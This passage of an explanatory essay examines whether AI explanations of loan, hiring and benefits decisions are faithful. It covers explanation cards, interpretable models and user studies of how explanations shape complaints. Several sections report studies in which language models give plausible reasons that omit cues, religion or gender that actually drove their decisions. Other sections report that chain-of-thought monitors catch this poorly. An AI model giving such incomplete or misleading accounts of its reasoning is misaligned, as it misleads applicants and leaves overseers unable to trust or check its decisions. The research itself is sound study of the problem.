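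*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports similar results for AI. The researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to BERT, a language model, after setting its internal weights at random so that it had learned nothing. Their analysis still found activity that seemed to track whether a review was positive. The standard statistical correction removes that result, but others are harder to remove. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly affected a network's output, can still look plausible after the network's weights are randomised.

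If explanations of a random network look as sensible as those of a trained network, looking sensible is no evidence that the trained network has learned sensible reasons. This is true even though an explanation of the random network might faithfully describe what it computes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same method on a randomised copy of the model and checking whether the explanations differ. Most of this evidence comes from images and text, so it does not show how often the problem affects tables of loan data. It does show why a bank shouldn't judge its explanations by whether they sound right to its staff.

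### Less accurate explanations for some groups

Averages can hide large differences between groups. The second bank's simple rule about card debt matched its model for 95 per cent of applicants. If one applicant in ten belongs to a minority group, the rule could match the model for 97 per cent of the majority and only 77 per cent of the minority. Software that minimises the total error does little to prevent this, because the larger group contributes most of the total.

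In their audit, Balagopalan and colleagues found significant gaps of this kind, and Popoola and Sheppard cite 2020 work by Begley and colleagues, who found that explanations were of systematically lower quality for demographic minorities. An applicant cannot detect the problem from a single letter, but a bank could measure how closely its explanations match its model in each group and publish the results.

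Explanations can also differ between groups because the model treats the groups differently. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The bank accepts both, but the explanations show that debt counted more heavily against one of them. If the explanations are accurate, the fault is in the model, and making the explanations look alike would only hide it. Comparing the explanations with each other doesn't show whether they are accurate, so the bank has to test whether each one is faithful to the model.

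### When an explanation rules nothing out

Omar's Shapley values were compatible with two quite different scores. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is general. If a model can be arbitrarily complex, the most common kinds of explanation reveal nothing about how it treats other cases.

The proof depends on a precise definition of "informative":

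1. Start with all the models that the bank might be using, as far as the reader knows.
2. Keep those that give the applicant the output the applicant actually received.
3. From these, keep those that would also produce the explanation the applicant received.
4. Draw a random sample of other people and ask which patterns of outputs the remaining models could give them.

The explanation is informative if step 3 has some chance of ruling out a pattern that was still possible after step 2. If a bank explained its refusal of Omar by repeating his score, the explanation would be perfectly faithful but would not rule out any patterns. An earlier version of the definition required the explanation to reduce the models' overall ability to fit random labels. The current requirement is weaker, so failing to meet it is more serious.

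The proof is easiest to follow for gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when each feature changes slightly. An applicant's gradient can't rule out any pattern of decisions about 1,000 other people. Any model that produces the pattern and gives the applicant the right output can be altered in a tiny region around the applicant until its gradient there matches the explanation. If the region is small enough to contain none of the 1,000 people, their decisions don't change.

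Shapley values can also fail to show how a model treats real people, even though they depend on its output for many hybrids of the applicant and other people. Every hybrid that matters shares at least one exact value with the applicant, such as an income of $38,412.17. If features vary continuously, a random sample will almost never include a person who shares such a value. A decision tree with unlimited questions can therefore separate each of the 1,000 people in a sample from all the hybrids, then give the hybrids whatever outputs produce the required Shapley values. Collecting more explanations does not help, because the same method works for any finite number of them.

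Counterfactuals are a partial exception. If the bank reports *some* set of features that would have led to approval, the reader learns only the model's decision at that point, because a complex model could do anything elsewhere. If it reports the *nearest* such set, the reader also learns that the model would refuse anyone whose features are closer to the applicant's, which is informative even about very complex models. However, the search methods used in practice do not guarantee finding the nearest set.

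Explanations become informative again if the reader knows that the model is simple enough. For example, Shapley values are informative about decision trees with a limited number of successive questions, and gradients are informative if they cannot change too quickly from one person to the next. Ulrike von Luxburg, a co-author, is due to present the result at NeurIPS in Paris on 9 December (NeurIPS, 2026).

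The theorem is a strong objection to using these explanations to predict what a model will do in other cases, including the applicant's own case a few years later. It is a weaker objection to using them to challenge a decision. Górski's applicant, for example, would have got the loan at 50 or younger. That counterfactual may be uninformative in the technical sense, but it still reveals that the model used age.

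Günther and colleagues also ask what a reader can rule out with certainty. They leave to future research the probable conclusions that someone might still draw if they had good reason to think that banks rarely use wildly irregular models. Their results cover only tabular data, not text or language models. They accept that post-hoc explanations can be a useful heuristic for tasks like debugging, and they regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

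### Stating what the reader may conclude

Günther, von Luxburg and four colleagues propose a remedy in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. They imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, whose bank tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save the money over two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be fine and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. With a complicated model, both assumptions can be false even though the counterfactual is true.

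The bank can test these assumptions because it has the model. An explanation card would report the results in ordinary language. The paper's sample card, produced from a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. Any larger amount will also do, the card adds, provided the applicant does not open a checking account. It says that housing and other loans make no difference, but warns that a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the decision.

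Cards for Shapley values are harder to write. A doctor who sees a chart of many patients in which the Shapley value for age rises with age may conclude that a 43-year-old patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. In one of the paper's examples, the prediction falls as that patient's age increases, because changing the age also changes the Shapley values of the other features. The paper's card adds a band to the chart showing how far the prediction can move when only age changes. If the band is very wide, the doctor knows not to draw such conclusions from the chart.

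A card cannot guarantee that the bank will still be using the same model in two years, and the paper does not test whether cards reduce misunderstandings among real users. It also acknowledges that some cards will only show that an explanation is useless, for instance because its advice fails if anything else changes slightly. Knowing this still helps a person who might otherwise spend two years following the advice.

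### Interpretable models and their cost

On a good card, the bank would tell Omar that he needs both a steady income and low debt, that either one alone would leave him at 10 points, and that his address will not matter once he has both. That is almost the bank's entire rule, so it could simply have sent him the rule. Rudin's alternative for high-stakes decisions is to use an interpretable model from the start, so that the explanation is the model and cannot be unfaithful to it.

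The usual objection to simple models is that they make more mistakes. Lundberg and Lee agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but they say that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets, which puts accuracy in tension with interpretability. If a complex model's error rate is even one percentage point lower, a bank that handles 10,000 loan applications avoids 100 mistakes, and in some of those it would have refused people who would have repaid.

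Rudin denies that such a loss is inevitable. Rudin finds that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on carefully prepared data with meaningful features, such as income and payment history. Developers who can read a model also notice and fix errors in the data, which can make the final system more accurate. If many models fit the data about equally well, as Thackshanaramana's comparisons suggest, there is a reasonable chance that one of them is simple.

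The three rules that matched COMPAS are impressive, but they do not guarantee that a simple model will do as well in other cases, such as at Dana's bank. The bank can find out by building both kinds of model and comparing them. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, or even banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. The first proposal seems hard to object to, since it would take little effort and would replace a general argument about accuracy with a figure for the decision at hand. If the complex model were much more accurate, the bank would have a good reason to keep it, and applicants would know how much accuracy they were getting in exchange for clarity.

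Rudin's proposal is harder to apply when the inputs are letters, medical notes or conversations. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Leonelli would use the language model to read the documents and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, to do the reasoning. In a benefits case, the language model might extract a claimant's employment status, income, residency and contributions, and the network would determine eligibility from these using rules experts had written in advance. The claimant could then dispute a particular step in the reasoning.

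This would let people inspect the rules, but not how the language model reads the documents. Leonelli describes the translation from language to the network's variables as the most uncertain part of the design. If the language model misread a payslip, the network would apply its rules correctly to the wrong income, so the claimant would also need to see what the system had extracted. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* instead tries to make the language model itself interpretable. It attributes the failures of post-hoc methods to ordinary training, which rewards a model only for its predictions and doesn't tie them to variables that people could use as an explanation.

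## Reasons that language models give for their own decisions

An ordinary credit model outputs only a number, so any explanation has to come from somewhere else. A language model can read a whole CV or benefits claim, make a decision and write out reasons for it in the same reply. Suppose Nadia applies for a job in an accounts department, and the employer uses a language model to screen CVs. The model rejects hers and adds:

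> "The candidate has solid bookkeeping experience but has never managed a team, which this role requires."

Nadia can understand this explanation without knowing anything about AI, and it reads like someone's memory of making the decision. But a language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next, so it can produce a sensible reason whether or not that reason affected the rejection.

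For benefits claims, ordinary software sometimes applies the eligibility rules and a language model only explains the result. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) compared explanations by 20 language models with the rules of seven systems, including US food assistance, public housing and student aid. Depending on the model, 74 to 97 per cent of the explanations named a reason that applied. When the language model makes the decision itself, there is no written rule to compare its explanation with.

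### Reasons written before and after the verdict

The employer can have the model write its reasons before its verdict. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and developers train *reasoning models* to write long ones. A language model's next words depend on all the text before them, so a sentence about managing a team can influence the verdict that follows. But that text also includes the CV. If Nadia's CV shows an 18-month gap in employment, the gap could affect the verdict without appearing in the reasoning. It could also make the model more likely to list her weaknesses, which would then lead to a rejection, even though the reasoning never mentions the gap.

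Alternatively, the employer can ask for a rationale after the model has given its verdict. This rationale cannot have influenced the verdict. The model writes it using the CV and the verdict, much as it could justify somebody else's decision.

A model's later account of its decision can omit reasoning that appears in its written reasoning trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts into models' reasoning and examined how the models explained their changed answers. When the inserted thoughts were extreme, Qwen3-8B disclosed their influence in 1.0 per cent of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1 per cent and Qwen3-235B in 17.9 per cent. With more plausible thoughts, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 35.3 per cent.

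*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it leaves out something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. If the gap and the lack of management experience both counted against Nadia, the model's sentence is incomplete. If only the gap counted, the sentence is also unsound.

### Tests with an added cue

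Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue, such as a remark that an expert would choose B. If the model switches to B, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's stated reasons mention it. If a cue changes 200 answers and the stated reasons mention it in 50 of those cases, the model scores 25 per cent.

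Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they used cues such as an authority's supposed opinion or a pattern in the position of the right answers, and these systematically influenced the models without being mentioned in their chains of thought. In 2025, Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that influenced it in only 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so the length of an explanation does not indicate that it is complete.

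Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. They also depended on how the cases were classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. An employer would probably send Nadia only the final answer.

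In most such tests, the cue is in the user's message, but a screening system also picks up information from files it retrieves. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open models, including the recent DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on questions where a user's preference might sway the answer. Sometimes the models received a plain summary of the preference, such as a political leaning, and sometimes only raw material like emails or browsing history. When an answer followed the preference, every model's reasoning was less likely to record a decision to follow it if the model had to infer the preference from raw material. It was also 8 to 77 percentage points less likely to record that decision if the preference came from a retrieved document. Neither telling the models to name their sources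 nor telling them that a monitor would read their reasoning reliably solved the problem.

Gema and colleagues did not test hiring, but their result is discouraging for it because CVs often reveal things like age or religion only indirectly. Cue tests also become less useful as models improve, because better models are less likely to follow a crude hint and so give fewer changed answers to examine.

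### Changing one fact about an applicant

A more realistic test changes a personal detail and compares both the decisions and the reasons. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, did this for seven models on hiring, lending and university admissions:

1. A language model reads a few applications and suggests attributes that might affect the decision, such as gender or a formal tone.
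2. For each attribute, a language model writes two versions of every application it is testing.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
4. The researchers compare how many applications succeed only in the first version with how many succeed only in the second.
5. They check whether the reasons cite the attribute in the cases where the decision changed.

The fourth step requires many applications, because a decision can change by chance. Suppose 60 of 1,000 applicants get a loan only if their application mentions a minority religion, and 23 only if it mentions a majority religion. Chance alone would produce about the same number of changes in each direction, so the difference of 37 applicants, or 3.7 percentage points, is the estimated effect of religion.

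Claude Sonnet 4 showed an effect of this size across 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Its reasons mentioned religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision had changed. Even that figure may overstate how often the model disclosed religion's influence, because it includes reasons that dismissed religion as irrelevant. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. Either explanation would have seemed reasonable to an applicant who saw only one.

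In the hiring test, five of the seven models favoured women without citing gender, and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people. Most of these effects were between 3 and 5 points. An earlier study of the same CVs found effects of 6 to 12 points. It also found that a chain of thought reduces bias, which Arcuschin and colleagues note is consistent with the smaller effects in their test. Writing out reasons may therefore improve a decision even when the reasons don't fully explain it. In lending, Gemma 3 27B favoured applications in a formal tone by 4.4 points.

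The models date from 2025, and later models may behave differently. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or unfair, and warn that quirks of the rewritten applications could affect its apparent direction. Because the effect was 3.7 points, religion made no difference to the decision for most applicants, so a letter that gives debt as the reason could be accurate for nearly all of them.

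### What fluent reasons do to readers

Many employers and agencies expect an official to catch the model's mistakes, so it matters how the model's stated reasons affect that official. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 students ten difficult visual puzzles each. Twenty worked alone, and the others saw answers from an AI that was right six times out of ten. When the AI was wrong, students who also read a language model's explanation rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for those who saw the AI's probability for each option.

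According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, argued that fluent explanations systematically increase people's reliance on AI. The more cautious August 2026 revision reports that differences in error-catching across the four groups with AI support fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). With only 20 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The groups also used different AI systems, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the explanations and a specialised puzzle-solving network supplying the probabilities. The gap between 16.2 and 37.5 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the explanations themselves caused the worse result.

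Explanations did better when Cohen and colleagues gave another 80 students logic questions from the US law school admission test. Students who read a language model's explanation corrected 47.5 per cent of its errors, compared with 35.0 per cent for those who saw probabilities and 27.5 per cent for those who saw only the answer. They were also the only group to outperform the model alone, answering 72.5 per cent of questions correctly compared with its 60 per cent.

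This may be because readers could check a verbal argument more easily against a written passage than against a picture. An official with Nadia's CV can likewise check in a minute whether it mentions managing a team. But the CV doesn't show whether the model rejected her for that reason, so even a careful official may correct factual errors and still miss an unstated influence on the decision.

iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study of people screening submissions to a social impact challenge run through MIT Solve. Recommendations from a language model improved their decisions. Adding a written explanation made people more likely to follow the recommendations, including wrong ones, but did not improve the results. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word also made people agree with the AI more often, without making them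 better at spotting its errors.

### Looking inside the model

If the reasons a model gives are unreliable, researchers might be able to check them against its internal calculations. As a language model processes a CV, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that distinguishes, for example, male from female applicants, then set that pattern to the same neutral value for everyone and run the model again. If the gap between its decisions for men and women shrinks, the model was probably using information about gender.

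*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) applied this method to hiring. Instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details to the task. The models could infer applicants' demographics from clues like college affiliations, and the resulting bias did not appear in their chains of thought. Neutralising the patterns for race and gender usually reduced the bias to under 1 per cent, and always to under 2.5 per cent, and largely preserved the models' performance.

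An auditor could use the same method to test Nadia's rejection. If the model accepted her after the auditor neutralised gender in the model, the sentence about managing a team would be incomplete at best. Changing the name on her CV is a simpler test, but it leaves clues to her gender elsewhere in the CV, and removing those might also remove relevant experience. The auditor would also need to make comparable changes to unrelated patterns in the model, to check whether any such change would reverse the decision.

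So far, this research has mainly shown that researchers can find and reduce average differences between groups, not that they can confirm a complete list of reasons for one decision. For example, an auditor who tests only for race and gender does not learn whether an employment gap affected the decision. The method also requires access to the model's internals. Nadia does not have this access, and her employer may not either if it rents the model from another company. She could use such evidence only through a regulator, a court or an expert with access, and she would need the result in plain words, such as "the model would have accepted the same CV from a man".

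Having a second AI read the chain of thought is easier, but it works less well. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna to judge whether other models had tailored their answers to a user's preference. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. Showing it the reasoning as well as the final answer raised its score by less than 0.02.

### Reasons that people can question

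Imperfect reasons may still contain useful information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision about a similar case. The gain is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes. If the observer is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the explanation has removed 9 of every 30 errors, a gain of 30 per cent. Gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover.

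A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that an outsider could not have guessed. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

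The observers were AI models, and people may benefit less. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations raised 28 participants' accuracy in predicting GPT-4's answers only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

Mayne and colleagues point out that people can also question a language model over several turns. A list of Shapley values doesn't allow this. Nadia could object that she supervised three people in an earlier job, or ask whether experience training new staff would count. Like its first explanation, the model's replies might not be faithful, but they would give her and the employer specific claims to check.

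Some of the reasons that models give for their decisions are easy to refute. In Rastogi's (2026) *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, small open models chose between possible answers to quiz questions and said what was missing from the profile of an answer they had rejected. In about 32 per cent of the specific complaints, the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. An applicant who knows her own CV could spot a mistake like this without technical help.

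When the fact really was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and asked the model again. In one part of the experiment, this changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence, but two other parts did not confirm this. The method is still useful for a single decision. Nadia's employer could copy her CV, add a line about managing a team, and run the model again. If it still rejected her, the lack of management experience could not be the whole explanation. If it accepted her, that experience probably mattered, although the employment gap might have mattered too.

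Larger models seem to be better at proposing such changes themselves. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that their suggested edits were more likely to change their own decisions. It also found that prompts could make the suggestions look more convincing but less faithful, so the employer would have to run the edited CV through the model before sending Nadia the advice.

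A stated reason can also be useful even if it had no effect on the model's decision. If the employer adopts it as the official ground for rejecting Nadia, she can ask whether the job requires management experience and whether the person hired had any. The employer must then defend the requirement or drop it. But if the employer can drop it and ask the model for another reason, Nadia may face a series of plausible objections that had nothing to do with her rejection.

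## How the choice of explanation can hide discrimination

An employer that can keep asking a language model for reasons has to decide which ones Nadia will see. It might show several versions of the letter to a few hundred people and send her the one they like best. If the model rejected her because she is a woman, the most popular version might not mention that, even though nobody would have lied to her.

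### Testing explanations on users

Researchers find it hard to define a good explanation in a way that suits everyone. Many instead show people different explanations and measure how well they understand the explanations, how much they trust the system or whether they know what to do next. John-Mathews (2021), in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, calls this the *empirical turn* and cites a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim as an example.

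Testing explanations on users helps because designers are poor judges of what other people will understand. *Making Power Explicable in AI* (Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh, 2025) describes showing neurosurgeons coloured maps of the brain scan regions that had influenced an AI's assessment of a tumour. One surgeon said the maps "were just pretty, but they didn't explain anything".

John-Mathews objects that a company running the tests has a reason to keep whichever explanation draws the fewest complaints. If the model discriminates, that will tend to be the explanation that reveals least about the discrimination. This can happen without anyone intending it. A company that judged explanations this way would see the Dublin court study, in which explanations lowered people's intention to appeal, as a success.

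John-Mathews proposes also judging explanations by their *denunciatory power*, meaning how well they let readers notice and object to an unethical decision.

### Eight versions of a refused loan

John-Mathews, then at Université Paris-Saclay in France, tested the objection in June 2020 on 800 people from a consumer panel run by the research company Kantar. They imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months, and that they had five years in employment, a car and one previous loan from the bank. John-Mathews based this profile on a woman in a set of 1,000 German credit records. The algorithm refused her, but would have accepted her if she had been a man.

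There were eight groups of 100. For four of them, the algorithm used gender, and "Gender: Female" appeared in the list of information it considered. Men in these groups therefore had to imagine that they had applied as women. For the other four groups, gender was in neither the algorithm nor the list. In each set of four, one group received no explanation, and the others received one of these:

- A points table showed how many points each answer earned and how many the applicant needed.
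- A chart of Shapley values had green bars for features that had helped the application and red bars for those that had counted against it.
- Two counterfactuals told people that the bank would have accepted them if they had asked for €3,000 to €4,000, or if they had planned to repay in less than 12 months.

Participants rated the fairness of the decision, their trust in it and their wish to contest it, and could also leave a comment. Overall, 46 per cent wrote a negative comment and the rest wrote nothing. About three quarters of the criticisms were *internal*: they engaged with the details, for example by pointing out a good employment record. The others were *external* and rejected the procedure as a whole, with comments such as "it is an arbitrary decision".

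The table shows the percentage of each group that wrote a negative comment:

| Explanation | Gender counted | Gender did not count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | Not reported |
| Points table | 51 | 35 |
| Shapley values | 55 | 44 |
| Counterfactuals | 38 | 39 |

When the refusal depended on gender, counterfactuals were the only type of explanation that drew significantly fewer negative comments than no explanation (p = 0.016). If counterfactuals had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 16 times in 1,000. A company that wanted to avoid criticism would therefore choose counterfactuals. People who saw them criticised the refusal about equally often whether or not it depended on gender, so the counterfactuals had no measurable denunciatory power in this experiment.

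Other research makes this choice more plausible. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) finds that users generally don't like counterfactuals unless the outcome was bad for them, such as a refused loan. So tests of what users prefer would tend to favour counterfactuals when an applicant might have something to contest.

### How much the experiment shows

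The counterfactuals could not have exposed the discrimination, because John-Mathews included only features that an applicant can change. Both groups read the same two sentences. "We would have accepted you if you had been a man" is also a counterfactual, and it would have made the problem clearer than a chart. So the experiment shows the effect of leaving out unchangeable features, rather than the effect of counterfactuals in general.

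A bank could have a good reason to leave these features out, since nobody can act on advice to be a man. But *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023) proposes that explanations are valuable to the people affected to the extent that they provide evidence that a past decision was unfair. By this standard, the sentence about being a man is the most valuable one the bank could send, because it suggests that the decision depended on the applicant's sex.

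We also need to know how people reacted when they received no explanation and gender had not counted. John-Mathews does not report this, but we can estimate it. If 46 per cent of 800 people wrote negative comments, there were about 368. The seven reported groups account for 317, leaving about 51 for the missing group, give or take 4 because of rounding. Compared with no explanation, counterfactuals therefore reduced the share of people who commented negatively by about 12 percentage points where gender did not count and by 17 where it did. Most of the reduction seems to have had nothing to do with hiding sexism. Perhaps people were less annoyed because they had learned what to do next. The company would still end up choosing the explanation that omits gender, but mainly because people find it more helpful or reassuring.

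A company's choice of explanation also depends on what it measures. When gender counted in the decision, the average fairness rating was 3.45 with either counterfactuals or the points table, and 3.48 with no explanation. A company that chose an explanation based on these ratings would have had no reason to prefer counterfactuals.

#### The points table

John-Mathews concludes that only Shapley values had significant denunciatory power. This holds for the ratings, where average fairness and trust both fell from 3.7 to 3.3 with Shapley values when gender counted, but not for the comments. Negative comments rose from 35 to 51 per cent with the points table (p = 0.02). The increase with Shapley values was smaller and not significant (p = 0.1).

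However, the points table contradicts the bank's refusal. In the preprint's appendix, the applicant's seven answers earn 44, 9, 35, 41, 37, 44 and 33 points, a total of 243. The bank accepts anyone with more than 210, so by its own table it should have approved the loan. The text below the table gives a total of 201, from only six numbers. These match the table for the version without gender, which suggests a copying error. Even a total of 201 would not make this a case of sexism, because men get only two points more than women, and the bank would also have refused a man with 203.

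If the participants saw this version, some may have complained because they noticed they qualified for the loan, and the 51 per cent figure would be poor evidence that the table exposed discrimination. If the error is only in the appendix, the figure could still be sound.

#### The wish to contest

The preprint reports people's wish to contest the refusal as a "claim rate". Among those who saw Shapley values, the rate was 66 per cent when gender counted and 43 per cent when it did not, with a p-value of 0.15. If these were shares of two groups of 100, the p-value would be about 0.001. The claim-rate p-values for the points table and the counterfactuals are also much too large, although the p-values for negative comments are about right.

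The percentages may really be averages. Participants answered this question on a scale from −2 to 2, so 66 per cent may stand for an average of 0.66. If the standard deviation is 1.1 points, the p-values for the three kinds of explanation are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.3, close to the 0.15, 0.3 and 0.3 that John-Mathews reports. On this interpretation, the difference in claim rate between no explanation (58 per cent) and counterfactuals (37 per cent) would be only about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, and the experiment would provide only weak evidence that counterfactuals discourage people from contesting decisions.

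#### Gender and education

John-Mathews also compared how different groups of readers responded to the points table and the Shapley values. When gender counted, the share of women who wrote negative comments rose from 34 to 49 per cent (p = 0.03), and the share of men from 46 to 56 per cent (p = 0.1). The share rose from 46 to 62 per cent (p = 0.01) among people with higher education, and from 31 to 40 per cent (p = 0.2) among others. John-Mathews infers that an explanation's denunciatory power depends on the reader, and worries that relying on explanations could increase inequality, because the least advantaged people are less likely to detect a problem.

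The comments alone do not establish this. The 15-point increase among women is significant and the 10-point increase among men is not, but chance could easily produce a 5-point difference between groups of this size. The same is true of the difference between 16 and 9 points for education. The kinds of criticism people made are more informative. External criticism, such as saying that banks should be more humane, may be right but does not identify the use of gender. It was more common among people without higher education (43 per cent) than among the rest (17 per cent).

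### Regulation or a different test

John-Mathews suggests two ways to deal with the problem, and the 2022 journal version of the article keeps both. The first is external regulation, in which regulators would decide what counts as an adequate explanation and auditors would examine algorithms without relying on users' reactions.

The second is to keep testing explanations on users, but add denunciatory power to the criteria. A designer would simulate an unethical decision, as John-Mathews did, and compare people's reactions with and without it. Because reactions vary, the designer would have to repeat the test with many kinds of people.

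The test result depends on the difference between the two reactions, so an explanation can't pass just by alarming everyone. Measured by negative comments, the points table scores 16, Shapley values 11 and the counterfactuals −1. The test would reject the explanation that a company would choose to minimise complaints.

That also means a company has little reason to run the test voluntarily, so the second remedy probably needs some of the first. A regulator could make the test compulsory or carry it out itself. In a similar online experiment, the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, tested whether different explanations of credit decisions helped people identify errors caused by incorrect data or by flaws in the algorithm's logic. Like audits of models, though, such tests cover only the wrongs that somebody thought to look for.

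### Loan officers who avoid explanations

A bank's staff could notice discrimination before any applicant receives a letter. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) examined whether people in this position want to know how an AI reached its predictions. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that 2,512 online participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender. They considered pairs of unemployed people who had each asked for $10,000 to cover living expenses. The AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10 per cent and the other's above 90 per cent. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both.

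*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), Chan's preregistered design, specified that a randomly selected participant's answers would determine what the lender actually did. Some participants received a bonus that did not depend on repayment, while others earned more if the borrower repaid.

About 80 per cent of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Participants whose bonus depended on loan repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. The difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced race and gender with arbitrary details, such as whether a borrower's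 phone number was odd or even, so these participants were not simply avoiding extra reading. Chan interprets their choice as wilful ignorance, because learning that the AI penalised someone for race or gender would have made it harder to follow its advice and collect the bonus.

Participants were more likely to override the AI when they learned from an explanation that it had penalised non-White or female borrowers. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, puts the increase at 7.4 percentage points. Some borrowers may therefore have missed out on a loan because a participant preferred not to see the explanation.

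Chan also found that the avoidance faded when participants expected a purely financial explanation. A bank that tested explanations on its staff and kept the kind they were most willing to read might therefore choose one that leaves out race and gender. That would be the same mistake a company makes when it chooses its letters by counting complaints.

People also undervalued explanations for reasons other than self-interest. In a second experiment, participants judged a loan that an AI had marked as high-risk, perhaps because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment, and said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. Chan then told them that the borrower had spent those two years studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because they could now disregard the AI's warning if it was based on the gap. But the amount they would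 pay fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose, by 23.7 per cent, only when Chan guided them through the reasoning.

The experiment is better evidence that this kind of avoidance exists than of how common it is in banks. Professional loan officers have more at stake than online participants working for a bonus, but they could also face an investigation if they ignored discrimination.

### When people notice bias and still follow it

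Even staff who read an honest explanation may not treat applicants more fairly. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 350 people predicted whether borrowers would repay small loans on time, with help from an AI's prediction. The researchers assigned artificial genders to the borrowers in real loan records so that women appeared to repay late more often. The AI used gender directly for some participants, while for others it used the borrower's university, so attendance at a women's college served as a proxy for gender.

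Each participant saw ten borrowers at a time. The AI predicted timely repayment for three of the five men but only two of the five women, so the women's success rate was 67 per cent of the men's. This is well below the 80 per cent threshold used as a rule of thumb in US discrimination law. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. The researchers used a simple model and calculated these contributions directly from its weights, so they did not need a second model to approximate it.

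Charts that included gender made people better at recognising that the AI was unfair, but charts that included the university instead made no significant difference. In both cases, people who saw the charts accepted fewer women than people who did not, which made their decisions less equal. The researchers suggest that the explanations may have helped people rationalise the AI's predictions instead of challenging them.

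A test that measures only whether people notice discrimination doesn't show whether they act on what they notice. A loan officer could tell a researcher that the AI is sexist and still follow its advice.

In the proxy case, the researchers also told people that the AI was biased and which colleges were mostly female. People without charts then rated the AI as less fair but did not make significantly more equal decisions. People who also had the charts began to accept more women. They may have needed both the general warning and some idea of how it applied to each borrower.

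Proxies also complicate John-Mathews's comparison because, as John-Mathews acknowledges, an algorithm that doesn't use gender can still treat women differently through other features. None of the explanations in the experiment would have revealed this.

### Explanation hacking

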